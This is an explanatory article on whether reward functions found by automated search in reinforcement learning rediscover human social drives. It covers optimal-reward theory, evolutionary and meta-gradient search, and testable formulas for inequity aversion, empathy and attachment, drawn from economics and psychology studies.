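# Comparing search-discovered reward functions with known human social drives

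## How a reward function is found by search, and what it means to rediscover a drive

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, tries out actions and learns to favour those that raise its score. The rule that produces the score is called the reward function, and a human designer usually writes it. Since the early 1990s, some researchers have had a computer search for the rule instead. The computer tries many reward functions, trains agents on each, and keeps the ones whose agents do best. When agents share a world with others, the winning reward function may score an agent on what happens to its neighbours, and people then describe the result with words from human psychology, such as empathy, fairness and sociability. These words attribute a social drive to the agent, meaning a motive that makes some state of another individual, or some relation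 to that individual, rewarding or aversive in itself. To judge whether the attribution is right, we need to know how the search works and decide what kind of likeness we mean by "rediscovered".

### Reward, policy and value

*Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (Singh, Lewis and colleagues, 2010) describes a toy world in which a bird lives on a grid of nine squares. Walls turn each of the three rows into a dead-end corridor. A worm lies at the far end of one corridor, and the bird can see it only when standing on the same square. Once the bird eats the worm, another appears at the end of one of the other two corridors. The bird lives for 10,000 steps.

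The bird is the agent. At every step it moves in one of four directions or eats, and its policy is the rule that picks the action from what the bird currently observes. The reward function then returns a number called the reward, such as 1 for a step on which the bird has just eaten and 0 for any other. Learning changes the policy to raise the total reward the agent can expect. Most algorithms discount the future, so a reward *t* steps away counts for only γ^*t* of its size, where γ is a number slightly below 1 (0.99 for the bird). The value of a situation is the discounted total the agent can expect from then on. A square next to a worm has a high value even though it gives no reward itself. Many experiments also divide a life into episodes, after each of which the activity restarts but the agent keeps what it has learned. The bird's life is one unbroken run, whereas *What Can Learned Intrinsic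 Rewards Capture?* (Zheng, Oh and colleagues, 2020) used lifetimes of 200 episodes in one of its environments.

An agent starts life with its reward function but has to learn its values. Singh and colleagues compare reward to what psychologists call primary reward, which evolution has built into an animal, and value to secondary reward, which attaches to anything the animal has learned to associate with primary reward. An agent that has found food wherever it found a neighbour will seek out neighbours, but only because they predict food. Psychologists concluded that curiosity was primary, partly because children explore too soon after birth to have learned the habit from being fed, and partly because a secondary reward stops motivating an animal unless primary reward keeps following it, while the chance to explore keeps motivating it without any other reward. By the same standard, an agent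 has a social drive only if its reward function contains a social term.

### The optimal reward problem

Searching for a reward function involves two nested processes. In the inner process, which lasts one agent's lifetime, the reward function stays fixed while the policy changes. In the outer process, the reward search changes the reward function across lifetimes, and in the simplest arrangement each new agent starts with an untrained policy. The search compares reward functions using a separate measure called fitness, such as the number of worms eaten or offspring left. To score a candidate reward function, the experimenter puts a new agent in a randomly drawn environment, lets it learn from the candidate for a whole life, and records its fitness. The candidate's score is the average fitness over many such lives.

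Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, turned this arrangement into a definition. The optimal reward function for a given agent is the one under which that agent, learning in its own way, reaches the highest expected fitness over the environments it might find itself in. The 2010 paper writes it as

$$r^*_A=\arg\max_{r\in R_A}\;\mathbb{E}_{E\sim P}\;\mathbb{E}_{h\sim\langle A(r),E\rangle}\,[F(h)]$$

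Here *A* is the agent, including its learning algorithm, and *R_A* is the set of reward functions that the agent's design can represent. The environment *E* comes from the distribution *P*. ⟨*A(r)*, *E*⟩ means the agent living in *E* and learning from *r*. The full history of one such life is *h*, and its fitness is *F(h)*. In *Strong Mitigation*, Bratman, Singh and colleagues describe the same structure as a search for good policies nested within a search for good reward.

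Rewarding the bird only for fitness, the number of worms it eats, works badly. With a reward of 1 for eating and 0 otherwise, it ate about 1.1 worms per life on average, while a bird that moved at random ate about 60. With the best reward function in the search, it ate about 409. That function put a weight of only 0.147 on eating, against 0.989 on taking an action that the bird had not recently taken from that square. The bird plans with a model of its world built on the assumption that its current observation is all there is to know. The model therefore predicts food where the bird has eaten before, and a bird rewarded only for eating gets stuck. Rewarding it for actions it has not taken recently drives it round all three corridors.

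The fitness score did not include curiosity. Curiosity emerged because it made up for a limitation in the agent. *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, by Sorg, Singh and Lewis, makes this point more generally. Rewarding fitness alone would be enough if the agent had a long enough life, a stationary world, full observation and an algorithm sure to converge. An optimal reward function therefore reflects the agent's limitations as well as its surroundings, and anyone who finds a "social" term in one should ask whether the term makes up for limited observation or a short life.

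The nesting also divides the work between the search and the agent's own learning. In another of the 2010 experiments, food sat inside two boxes whose positions varied between environments, and the experimenters compared 54,000 reward functions. The best ones rewarded the moment a box opens, which helps in every environment. The agent had to learn the boxes' positions itself. In one version, no food appeared during the first half of life, and agents with the best reward function spent that time opening boxes anyway, which looks very much like play.

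### Evolution and meta-gradients

Researchers can try every candidate when a reward function has a handful of settings. A neural network has too many settings for that, so they mostly use one of two methods.

Evolutionary search keeps a population of reward functions. *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (Goldie, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes its main operations: mutation randomly changes members, crossover mixes two of them, and selection determines which go on to the next generation. Some simulations have no central selection step. In *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action by Simulating Birth and Death* (Kanagawa and Doya, 2024), agents that keep up their energy live longer and have more children, and each child inherits its parent's reward function with some random noise. A related method, evolution strategies, keeps one central set of weights θ,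 scores many randomly perturbed copies, and moves θ towards the copies that did well. It estimates the direction of improvement as the average of ε*F*(θ+σε)/σ, where ε is the random perturbation, σ is its size, and *F* is the score. All these methods need only the outcome of each life, not the details of how the agent learned during it, though the search may have to run a very large number of lives.

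Meta-gradients open the box. Each time the agent learns, its new policy weights depend on the old ones and on the rewards it received, and hence on the parameters η of the reward function. If every step of that dependence is differentiable, calculus gives the effect of a small change in η on the updated policy, and from there on fitness. In the version that Zheng and colleagues use, the gradient is

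$$\nabla_\eta J=\mathbb{E}\left[G\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a|s)\,\nabla_\eta\theta\right]$$

where *G* is the task reward over the remaining lifetime, π_θ(*a*|*s*) is the probability that the policy with weights θ takes action *a* in situation *s*, and the last factor traces how the reward parameters shaped those weights. A lifetime can contain thousands of updates, too many to differentiate through, so they stop after a fixed number and train a second network to estimate what the rest of the life will bring.

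That shortcut may cause a search to miss social motives. Jackson, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Discovering Temporally-Aware Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, compared evolution strategies with truncated meta-gradients as ways to find a learning rule that could take account of how much training time remained. Evolution strategies, which scored whole lifetimes, found rules that adapted to the length of training. Truncated meta-gradients found no such rules and gave lower returns at every length. The experiment concerned learned objectives in grid worlds, so it bears on reward functions only by analogy, though a close one. Sparing a neighbour may bring a benefit long after the act, and a search that scores only the next few updates can miss that benefit. If such a search finds no social drive, that is weak evidence that none would have been useful.

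Automated discovery now extends well beyond rewards. *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Farquhar and colleagues, 2025) applies it to learning rules at scale. In a newer approach, a language model proposes candidates as program code. Goldie and colleagues note that this typically requires evaluating tens of algorithms, whereas symbolic evolution requires thousands. But the approach is poorly suited to supporting claims of rediscovery, because a language model was trained on a great deal of text about fairness and empathy, and a reward function it proposes may be copied from that text.

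### Behaviour, function and mechanism

Liu, Singh and colleagues (2014) extended the optimal reward idea from single agents to several. In *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2019) evolved small reward networks that receive other agents' rewards as input. It is natural to describe such a result as "it rediscovered empathy", but that sentence could make any of three separate claims: that the agents behave as empathic people do, that the reward function values situations much as human empathy does, or that the underlying mechanisms are similar.

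A claim about behaviour needs records of what agents do in situations matched to those in which people show the drive, including situations in which people would not help. A well-fed forager that leaves food for a hungry neighbour may be acting from empathy, but it may also have learned that fed neighbours return the favour, or its reward function may penalise eating when full. If it has learned to expect a favour, the neighbour's welfare has value for it because it leads to later reward, but is not itself rewarded. Behaviour is the easiest evidence to collect but the least conclusive. Wang and colleagues found that groups with a shared, evolved reward network did as well as groups with a hand-written dislike of inequality, but equal performance does not show whether the two reward functions have anything in common.

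A claim about function is about which number the reward function assigns to each situation. It can be tested by giving the function situations directly, changing only the other individual's condition, and comparing the outputs with those of a formula for the human drive. The raw numbers must be compared carefully, because adding a constant to every reward leaves the optimal behaviour unchanged.

Thirst, though not a social drive, shows that a reward function found by search can match a drive in common situations without matching it in rare ones. In the 2009 experiments of Singh and colleagues, an agent gained fitness only by eating, but could not eat while thirsty. Among 3,240 reward functions, all those that outperformed the best one that ignored thirst penalised thirst in a hungry agent. The best of them gave −0.05 for being hungry and thirsty and −0.01 for being only hungry. For hungry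 agents, then, the search rediscovered thirst. But the same function gave a fed agent 1.0 when thirsty and 0.5 when not, so it rewarded thirst instead of penalising it. Fed states were so rare that the experimenters left them out when they calculated the penalty, and getting them right would probably have improved fitness little.

A match in function also doesn't guarantee a match in behaviour, because a reward function affects behaviour only through learning. The worm-loving bird's reward function agreed perfectly with its fitness, yet the bird ate far too little. An agent could likewise have a perfect reward function for empathy but die before learning how to help anyone.

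Mechanism is how the reward is produced. On one account of human empathy, seeing another person in pain engages some of the machinery that handles one's own pain. To claim the same of an agent, a researcher would have to find the parts of its network that carry the neighbour's state, alter them, and show that the reward changes as the human account predicts. Agreement in function is not enough, because a lookup table can return the same numbers as a brain. The machinery that learns from reward can vary too. Zheng and colleagues trained a reward function with one kind of learning algorithm and then used it successfully to train agents with another. Conversely, two agents might detect a neighbour's distress with identical circuits but attach opposite signs to it, making one compassionate and the other spiteful. Kanagawa and Doya relate three components that neuroscientists distinguish in the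 brain's reward system, liking, wanting and learning, to the reward function, the policy and the learning of values, respectively. This mapping is a useful guide to which part plays which role, but it doesn't explain how either system carries out those roles.

### Why people want the comparison

One reason for the comparison is to test theories of how motives evolved. Reward systems leave no fossils, and Kanagawa and Doya simulate their evolution because it is difficult to observe in real animals. Wang and colleagues suggest that kin selection or reciprocity might leave different weights in a reward network, which would offer clues to where different social biases come from. Testing such theories requires a comparison at the level of function, because they are about which outcomes evolution made rewarding. Even then, a simulation can show only that a drive could arise under certain conditions.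 The results can also conflict with the theory. Kanagawa and Doya expected a negative reward for movement, something like fatigue, because movement uses energy, but their populations split between a slightly negative reward and a strongly positive one.

The other reason is practical. Steven Byrnes, a researcher in AI safety, asks how to give good motives to a hypothetical future system that learns much as a brain does. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* treats innate human social and moral drives as a "possible jumping-off point", and says that what code would produce good prosocial motivations is an unsolved question. In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, revised in 2025, Byrnes proposes reverse-engineering the innate reactions of the hypothalamus and brainstem that contribute to social behaviour, and gives examples of the kinds of algorithm to look for,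 without claiming that they are complete or accurate. That approach starts from the human brain. A reward function found by search could at most supply another candidate, and a designer who wanted to use it would need evidence from the new agent about behaviour as well as function, because the same reward can lead to different habits in a different learner.

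## Stating inequity aversion, empathy and attachment as testable formulas

Anyone who claims that a learned reward function matches human fairness or empathy must state what value the human drive would assign in the same situation. Inequity aversion is the easiest case, because economists have a formula with two coefficients and have estimated both many times. Empathy has a simple formula, but it covers only part of what people mean by the word. Psychologists have criteria for attachment but no standard equation, so the equation below is built from those criteria.

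### Inequity aversion

People often refuse money rather than accept an unfair split from one other person, yet in competitive markets they accept splits that are far worse. Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition and Cooperation*, explained both patterns by supposing that some people dislike unequal outcomes. For two people, they wrote the satisfaction of person *i* as

$$U_i=x_i-\alpha_i\max(x_j-x_i,0)-\beta_i\max(x_i-x_j,0)$$

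where *x_i* is what person *i* receives and *x_j* is what the other person receives. The coefficient α is the cost to *i* of each unit by which the other is ahead, which is disadvantageous inequity. The coefficient β is the cost of each unit by which *i* is ahead, which is advantageous inequity. Fehr and Schmidt assumed that β is never larger than α, and that it lies between 0 and 1.

For someone with α = 0.5 and β = 0.25, the formula gives 6 when both people receive 6. If the other person's share rises to 10, it gives 6 − 0.5 × 4 = 4, although this person still receives 6. If this person receives 10 and the other receives 6, it gives 10 − 0.25 × 4 = 9. Being ahead is still better for this person than being equal at 6, but by 3 instead of the 4 that a selfish person would gain.

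The same coefficients predict behaviour in the ultimatum game, where a proposer offers a split of a sum and a responder either accepts it or rejects it, leaving both with nothing. If the sum is 10, an offer of 2 is worth 2 − 0.5 × 6 = −1 to our responder, who rejects it. An offer of 3 is worth 1, so the responder accepts. The lowest acceptable share is α/(1 + 2α), here a quarter. Real responders often reject low offers, and Fehr and Schmidt found almost no offers below a fifth of the sum in the experiments they reviewed.

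At β = 0.5, a person who is ahead is indifferent between keeping a dollar and giving it to the other person. Fehr and Schmidt kept β below 1 because someone with β = 1 would throw a dollar away just to narrow the lead, which they thought very implausible. They set no upper limit on α. Someone with α = 4 who is behind will give up a dollar if doing so costs the other person $1.25.

To test a reward network, it helps to rearrange the formula as Fehr and Charness (2024), in *Social Preferences*, do in their review of the field. Collecting the terms for each person gives

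$$U_i=\begin{cases}(1+\alpha)x_i-\alpha x_j & \text{when } i \text{ is behind}\\(1-\beta)x_i+\beta x_j & \text{when } i \text{ is ahead}\end{cases}$$

Inequity aversion is thus a weight on the neighbour's payoff that changes sign at equality. With the coefficients above, one more unit for the neighbour should lower the agent's reward by 0.5 when the agent is behind and raise it by 0.25 when it is ahead. One more unit for both should always add exactly 1. The point where the sign changes must also move with the agent's own payoff. If a network's response changes sign when the neighbour holds more than five units, whether the agent holds two or ten, the network is responding to the neighbour's wealth without comparing it with the agent's own.

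Other sign patterns correspond to other motives. The network is altruistic if the neighbour's gain raises the reward whether the network is ahead or behind, and spiteful if the gain lowers the reward in both cases. Aversion to being behind has a positive coefficient in some papers and a negative one in others, so reusing a coefficient requires checking the equation it came from.

With more than two people, Fehr and Schmidt average the comparisons over all the others. They also assume that people care only about gaps between themselves and others, which gives a further test. If two neighbours are both richer than the agent, moving a unit from one to the other should leave the agent's reward unchanged, as long as both stay richer. If the network's reward changes, it either penalises inequality more broadly or weights one neighbour differently from the other.

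To apply the formula to an agent's life, the researcher has to define what counts as a payoff. In an experiment, the payoff is the money a person takes home. Two foragers who take turns eating get unequal amounts at every step but equal amounts over the day, so comparing single steps would penalise a fair arrangement. The drive formula therefore needs a running total of each individual's payoffs, and the researcher has to choose how far back it goes.

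### How much people dislike inequality

Fehr and Schmidt chose their coefficients to fit earlier ultimatum experiments. They assumed that α is 0 for 30% of people, 0.5 for 30%, 1 for 30% and 4 for 10%, which averages 0.85. Their β values average about 0.32. Later estimates support their average for β better than their average for α. *Meta-Analysis of Distributional Preferences Estimates* (Nunnari and Pozzi, 2022) combined 289 estimates from 40 articles and found a mean α of 0.467 (95% interval 0.302 to 0.642) and a mean β of 0.331 (95% interval 0.266 to 0.396).

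Of the 145 individual estimates of α, 57 were zero or negative. In the 140 cases with both coefficients, α was larger than β only 57 times, so most cases did not fit the assumption that being behind hurts more than being ahead. The two coefficients were essentially uncorrelated. A β above α therefore does not make a reward network less humanlike, and finding one aversion gives no reason to expect the other.

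The estimates also depend on the task. The raw mean of α was 0.63 in games where the other person's choices also counted, and 0.12 when one person simply chose between allocations. The raw mean of β was lower in games (0.11) than in simple choices (0.31). Nunnari and Pozzi think that α in games also captures reciprocity, since a person who refuses an unfair offer may be punishing the proposer as well as avoiding unequal payoffs. A reward network that receives two payoffs and no record of who did what is closer to the simple choice. Using a later version of the meta-analysis, Fehr and Charness report an α of 0.266 and a β of 0.387 for dictator experiments, in which one person alone decides the split. These values are a better target for such a network than the overall averages.

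An average may also fail to describe any individual. In *The Many Faces of Human Sociality*, Bruhin, Fehr and Schunk (2018) had 174 Swiss university students choose between many pairs of allocations, then used a statistical model to sort them into types without specifying the types beforehand. About 40% were strong altruists, who would pay 86 cents to give the other person a dollar when ahead and 19 cents when behind. About half were moderate altruists, who would pay 15 and 7 cents. The remaining 10% would pay to reduce the other person's income when behind, but were otherwise selfish. No type disliked inequality both when ahead and when behind, so the standard formula with two positive coefficients fitted none of the three groups.

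The figures for the last group also show how easy it is to set the wrong target. Bruhin and colleagues report that its members would spend 78 cents to take a dollar from someone ahead of them. Nunnari and Pozzi list a coefficient of 0.437 for the group, which gives about 30 cents in the formula above (0.437/1.437). It is safer to compare a network with the coefficient than with an amount in cents.

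In the studies that Fehr and Charness tabulate, 7% to 12% of people in student samples disliked both kinds of inequality, compared with 23% to 68% in broad samples of Danes, Germans and Americans. "Human inequity aversion" is therefore a range of coefficients that depends on who took part. Anyone claiming that a search rediscovered it should name the population and the task, and say whether the match is to an average across people or to one type of person.

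People also care about how an inequality arose. Fehr and Schmidt treated equality as the fair outcome because their participants arrived as equals and received their roles at random. In an experiment by Cappelen and colleagues (2007), described by Fehr and Charness, people invested money at a rate of return set by chance, then divided the combined proceeds. Cappelen and colleagues estimated that 43.5% favoured an equal split whatever anyone had invested, 38.1% favoured dividing in proportion to investment and ignoring luck, and 18.4% thought each person should keep what they had produced. A reward network whose only inputs are two food totals can express the first ideal but not the others, because it has no information about effort.

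Selfish behaviour does not refute the formula either. Suppose two responders compete for an offer of 3% of a sum, which either can accept. Refusing does not prevent the inequality if the other responder accepts, so even a strongly inequity-averse responder takes the 3%. Agents with exactly the Fehr–Schmidt reward could still look selfish in such a world, so the coefficients have to be read from the reward function rather than inferred from behaviour.

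### Is the aversion to having more innate?

The two forms of inequity aversion develop at different ages. *Social Influences on Inequity Aversion in Children* (McAuliffe, Blake and colleagues, 2013) reports that aversion to getting less than a peer, the disadvantageous form, begins at around four years, and aversion to getting more, the advantageous form, at around eight. *The ontogeny of fairness in seven societies* (Blake, McAuliffe, Corbit and colleagues, 2015) tested 866 pairs of children aged 4 to 15. By middle childhood, children in all seven societies would give up a reward to avoid getting less than a peer. Only children in the United States, Canada and Uganda would also give one up to avoid getting more, and they began doing so at a later age.

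Blake takes this pattern to suggest that children learn from their culture to dislike having more than others. Felix Warneken, another member of the team, was more cautious. In *A focus on fairness* (2015), a news report on the study, he pointed out that the aversion might emerge in adulthood in the other four societies. *The Altruism Prioritization Engine* cites evidence that babies as young as four months expect people to share resources equally, but this does not settle the question, because a baby can expect equal shares without disliking unequal ones.

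A more direct test is to try to teach the aversion, as Zhang, FeldmanHall and colleagues did with 200 American adults in *Advantageous and disadvantageous inequality aversion can be taught through learning of others' preferences*. Participants first played as responders in the ultimatum game, with splits ranging from 90 cents for the proposer and 10 for the responder to the reverse. They then made 100 decisions on behalf of another responder, the "teacher", and after each one saw what the teacher would have preferred. Half the participants had a teacher who objected only to getting less than the proposer, while the rest had one who usually objected to getting more as well. Finally, participants decided for themselves again.

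Compared with the first group, participants whose teacher disliked both kinds of inequality increased their refusals of a 70-cent share by 10 percentage points more, and of a 90-cent share by 15 points more. Their fairness ratings of the same offers fell by about one point more on a seven-point scale. In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues gave no feedback on the most extreme splits, but the groups still came to differ on the 90-cent share. The researchers concluded that people had inferred the teacher's general attitude to inequality and partly adopted it.

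The eLife reviewers were less sure, and the editors rated the evidence "incomplete". One reviewer pointed out that the study had no group without a teacher. In the second experiment, refusals of the 90-cent share fell after exposure to the teacher who accepted favourable splits but did not change significantly after exposure to the teacher who refused them, so participants may have learned to take the money rather than to turn it down. The reviewer also noted that people could generalise from one offer to a similar one without forming any picture of the teacher's preferences.

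The Fehr–Schmidt formula also casts doubt on what these people learned. Accepting 90 cents when the proposer gets 10 is worth 90 − 80β, and refusing is worth 0. Refusing is better only if β is above 1.125, which is outside the range Fehr and Schmidt allowed. A modest rise in β cannot produce these refusals. A learned rule about which offers a decent person refuses would fit them more naturally.

Some children also act outside that range. Antfolk, Marklund and colleagues (2023), in *No Signs of Inclusive Fitness or Reciprocal Altruism in Advantageous Inequity Aversion*, tested 120 Finnish children aged four to eight. Those aged five to eight preferred to throw a resource away rather than keep it and have more than another child, which requires β above 1 in the formula. They found no sign that the behaviour followed kinship or the prospect of a returned favour, two of the usual evolutionary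 explanations.

The case for β as an innate reward is therefore weak. Showing that β can be taught would not be enough to establish this, because a person can be born with a drive that experience then strengthens. FeldmanHall and colleagues had earlier taught people to refuse more *disadvantageous* offers, yet aversion to such offers has appeared in every society that Blake and colleagues tested. The variation in β between societies is stronger evidence against innateness, although Warneken's caution applies to it. If a reward search produces a positive β, the researcher can say that the reward function agrees with the preferences of many adults, but the evidence does not show that evolution built the same term into people.

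Even the aversion to having less may partly be a simpler reaction, frustration at getting less than was possible. *The ontogeny of children's social emotions in response to (un)fairness* reports that people reject a low share more often when a partner gets more, but also reject low shares when nobody else is affected. Sending the extra food to an empty square that the agent can see would test a reward network for the same effect, because this should remove any reaction based on social comparison but leave frustration. The same ambiguity affects research on animals, where a meta-analysis by Ritov, Völter and colleagues (2024) found no evidence of inequity aversion.

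### Empathy

Psychologists use the word "empathy" for several different responses. Emotional contagion is catching another's state without necessarily knowing where it came from, as when one crying baby sets off another. In affective empathy, another's state changes one's own, and in most definitions the person also knows that the feeling began with someone else. Knowing another's state, often called cognitive empathy, need not involve any feeling, so a swindler can understand a victim's fear without feeling anything. Concern is wanting the other to be better off, which a nurse can do without sharing a patient's fear.

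The simplest drive formula adds the other's reward to one's own:

$$R_i=r_i+w\,r_j$$

Here *r_i* is the reward the agent would receive if it were alone, *r_j* is the neighbour's reward, and *w* is the weight the agent puts on the neighbour's reward. With *w* = 0.5, an agent gives up one unit of its own reward if the neighbour gains more than two. A negative *w* represents spite. An agent that only knows the neighbour's state has *w* = 0, because its policy may use that state to choose actions but its reward ignores it. Finding the neighbour's hunger encoded in an agent is therefore not evidence of affective empathy.

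The Swiss students' choices give rough human values for *w*, which is the amount a person will pay to raise another's payoff by a dollar. For Bruhin and colleagues' strong altruists, it was 0.86 when ahead and 0.19 when behind. A single constant therefore doesn't fit even the most generous group, whose weight changes more than fourfold. A constant also cannot change sign, and Fehr and Charness object to simple altruism in general because the same people will pay to raise another's income in one experiment and to lower it in the next. These are also weights on money, and someone may give money from duty or for their self-image without feeling anything of the recipient's state.

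The formula also assumes that the agent has access to *r_j*. People have to estimate another person's state from cues such as a face or a cry. Experimenters can remove the need for this estimate by feeding one agent's reward directly into another's network, as Wang and colleagues did. If a network receives only the neighbour's visible energy level, the formula should contain an estimate of the neighbour's state, and the comparison has to allow for errors in that estimate.

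The most serious omission is the difference between being upset by suffering and wanting it to end. Compare two versions of the drive:

$$R_i^{\text{distress}}=r_i+w\,v_j\,r_j \qquad\qquad R_i^{\text{concern}}=r_i+w\,\hat r_j$$

In the distress version, *v_j* is 1 while the agent can perceive the neighbour and 0 otherwise. In the concern version, *r̂_j* is the agent's best estimate of the neighbour's reward, whether or not the neighbour is in view, so the agent needs memory. Suppose the neighbour is in pain, with *r_j* = −1, and *w* = 0.5. The distressed agent loses 0.5 per step while it watches, and can stop the loss by helping or by walking away. If walking away sacrifices less reward than helping, it will learn to walk away. The concerned agent keeps losing 0.5 per step after it leaves, so it can stop the loss only by helping.

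*Is Empathic Emotion a Source of Altruistic Motivation?* (Batson, Duncan and colleagues, 1981) tested this difference in people. Forty-four students watched a woman who appeared to be receiving electric shocks, and could offer to take her place. Some could leave early, while others would have to keep watching. The experimenters also varied how similar the woman's attitudes were to the student's, to raise or lower empathy. When students felt little similarity, 64% offered to help if they had to stay, but only 18% if they could leave. When they felt similar to her, 82% offered to help if they had to stay and 91% if they could leave. The distress formula predicts the first pattern, and the second fits concern.

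Psychologists still disagree about what the second pattern means. Batson took it as evidence of a truly altruistic motive. Robert Cialdini and colleagues argued that people who feel close to someone partly see themselves in that person, or help in order to relieve their own sadness. Part of this dispute doesn't apply to a reward function, because any term for the neighbour's welfare is by construction part of the agent's own reward. The researcher can still ask whether the term depends on the neighbour's actual state or only on the agent's view of it.

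The brain evidence is disputed too. Singer, Seymour and colleagues (2004) scanned 16 women while either they or their partners received painful shocks. Parts of the anterior insula and anterior cingulate cortex, which are involved in the unpleasantness of pain, responded in both cases. The regions that register where on the body pain occurs responded only to the women's own pain. Krishnan and colleagues (2016) later found that the patterns of brain activity that predicted people's own pain did not predict their responses to pictures of other people's injuries. A researcher who claims that a network shares the human mechanism of empathy is therefore comparing it with a mechanism that neuroscientists have not agreed on.

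The formulas cannot separate emotional contagion from affective empathy. The usual difference is whether the individual knows whose feeling it is, but an agent with that knowledge and an agent without it can compute the same reward. Reward outputs could at most support the broader claim that another's state changes an agent's own reward, which covers both.

### Attachment

The British psychiatrist John Bowlby proposed that infants have an inborn system that keeps them close to a particular caregiver. Mary Ainsworth, a developmental psychologist who worked with Bowlby, described how this attachment can be observed in a child's behavior. An attached child tries to stay near the caregiver, protests when they are separated, goes to the caregiver when frightened, and explores more confidently when the caregiver is there. Ainsworth added that the bond lasts over time and that nobody else can simply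 replace the caregiver.

Ainsworth's main test, the Strange Situation, puts a one-year-old in an unfamiliar room for a series of short episodes as the caregiver and a stranger come and go. The reunions are especially informative. Van IJzendoorn and Kroonenberg (1988) combined nearly 2,000 of these tests from eight countries. About 65% of children were secure; they welcomed the caregiver back and settled. About 21% were avoidant, showing little protest and turning away at reunion, and 14% were resistant, staying upset even while seeking contact. Most psychologists count all three groups as attached, so a child can be attached without showing loud distress. A reward function is easier to test than a child in one way, because the researcher can read the penalty for separation directly, even if the agent has learned not to act on it.

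Infants do not start out attached to anyone in particular. Schaffer and Emerson (1964) followed 60 babies in Glasgow and found that the younger ones protested when almost anyone stopped paying attention to them. From about seven months, most protested at the absence of specific people. The earlier stage corresponds to a reward for being near anyone, such as a bonus *b* whenever someone is within two squares. The later stage needs a more complex formula, because the reward must depend on who is nearby.

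One way to write it is to give every individual *j* a score *F_j* that grows with contact:

$$F_j\leftarrow F_j+g(t)\,c_j(t)$$

Here *c_j(t)* is the care or contact that *j* provides at time *t*, and *g(t)* is large early in life and small afterwards. The individual with the highest score becomes the attachment figure, *k*. The reward is then

$$R_i=r_i-\lambda\max(\hat d_{ik}-d_0,\,0)$$

where *d̂_ik* is the distance to *k* as the agent perceives or remembers it, *d_0* is a comfortable distance, and λ sets how unpleasant separation is. Bowlby described the system as maintaining a distance that shrinks when the child is frightened, tired or ill. In the formula, danger would lower *d_0* or raise λ.

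If λ = 0.1, *d_0* = 2 and the attachment figure is 12 squares away, the penalty is 0.1 × (12 − 2) = 1. The penalty is still 1 when a friendly stranger is on the next square, whereas an agent rewarded for any company would receive its full bonus. Swapping the caregiver for a stranger at the same distance is therefore the most useful single test, and every part of the formula is necessary to pass it as a human would.

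Without individual recognition, the network cannot distinguish *k* from the stranger, so it can reward only company in general. Even with recognition, a network without memory cannot produce distress at separation, because once *k* has left, the agent's observations are the same as those of an agent that never had a caregiver. The learning period makes the bond last. If *g(t)* stayed high throughout life and old scores faded, the attachment figure would become whoever had been around most recently. The agent would miss a companion for a while, but a few days with a stranger would replace the bond. If evolution had put a fixed target in the reward function, such as "the individual with this marking", the agent would seek that individual without having formed any bond during its life. Evolution would therefore have to supply a rule for choosing the target, and the agent's experience would determine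 who the target is.

An agent may also stay near a caregiver only because closeness predicts food. Early learning theorists explained human attachment similarly. Harry Harlow's experiments in the 1950s provided strong evidence against this view. Infant monkeys clung to a cloth-covered artificial mother for most of the day, even when a bare wire one supplied the milk. To rule out the food explanation for an artificial agent, a researcher can compare its reward with the caregiver near and far while keeping food the same.

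Psychologists disagree about several parts of this formula. Bowlby thought that infants have one principal figure, but most of the Glasgow babies had formed several attachments by 18 months. The formula would fit those babies better if it added up penalties over several figures, each weighted by its score, instead of using a single *k*. Children adopted after infancy can form new attachments, so *g(t)* should fall gradually and perhaps never reach zero. Some researchers have argued that the Strange Situation partly measures temperament, or that it reflects Western ideas of how a child should behave. There are no agreed human values for λ, *d_0* or *g(t)*, so a researcher can test a network for the structure of attachment but can't compare its coefficients with human ones, as is possible for α and β.

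### The signatures side by side

Each prediction in the table assumes that the researcher changes only the condition named and holds everything else fixed, including the agent's own food.

| Drive | Inputs the reward network needs | Predicted change in reward | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aversion to having less | Own and neighbour's payoffs, totalled over time | Falls when a richer neighbour gains | The same fall when the gain goes to an empty square; a threshold that does not move with the agent's own payoff |
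| Aversion to having more | Own and neighbour's payoffs, totalled over time | Rises when a poorer neighbour gains | No change, or a fall; if the rise continues after the neighbour overtakes, the drive is altruism |
| Affective empathy | Signs of the neighbour's current state | Falls when a visible neighbour's state worsens; rises when it improves | A response only when the neighbour's state affects the agent's own food or safety; the neighbour's state present in the network but without effect on reward |
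| Concern | Signs of the neighbour's state, and memory of them | Stays low after the agent leaves a suffering neighbour; rises on news that the neighbour has recovered | Full relief as soon as the neighbour is out of sight |
| Attachment | Identity of each individual, memory of past contact, own age or stage of life, and distance | Falls when the familiar individual leaves, even if a stranger takes its place; falls further in danger | Equal reward for any companion; no penalty once the individual is out of sight; a new target after brief contact late in life |

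## Checking what the search was able to find

A reward search picks the best reward function from a set that an experimenter chose in advance. It cannot find fairness if nothing in the set expresses it, and finding concern for others tells us very little if nearly every candidate expresses some. Anyone interpreting a result should begin by listing what else the search could have returned. That list depends on which facts about the neighbour enter the reward function and how the function combines them mathematically. Which candidate wins depends on the selection rule, meaning whose success counts and who meets whom.

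### What the reward function receives

The table at the end of the previous section lists the inputs that each drive needs, and a search cannot find a drive if any of those inputs is missing. For example, if the only social input is whether a neighbour is nearby, the reward function can express only a liking for company or a dislike of it. Favouritism towards kin, which is not in the table, needs an input that distinguishes relatives from strangers.

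A search cannot distinguish between rewards based on inputs that always change together. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a standard game about cooperation, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. If the payoffs never vary, a reward for "we both cooperated" is also a reward for "we both received this amount". To separate the two, the experimenter would have to vary the payoffs without changing the actions.

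An input can also be available without affecting selection. In the thirst experiment described earlier, fed agents were so rare that their reward for thirst hardly affected fitness. Similarly, if neighbours in a simulated world nearly always have as much food as the agent, the weight on the difference in food will drift with random mutation, and its final value means little.

For the inputs, then:

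- List everything the reward function receives, separately from what the policy receives.
- Cross out every drive formula that needs a missing input.
- Look for inputs that rose and fell together throughout the search, and treat them as one input when naming the motive.
- Check how often each input varied in a way that could change fitness.

### A search over rewards for cooperation

In *Learning to Cooperate*, Dridi and Akçay (2018) asked whether cooperating could evolve to be rewarding in itself. Their model is unusually useful here because they examined this question with two forms of reward function.

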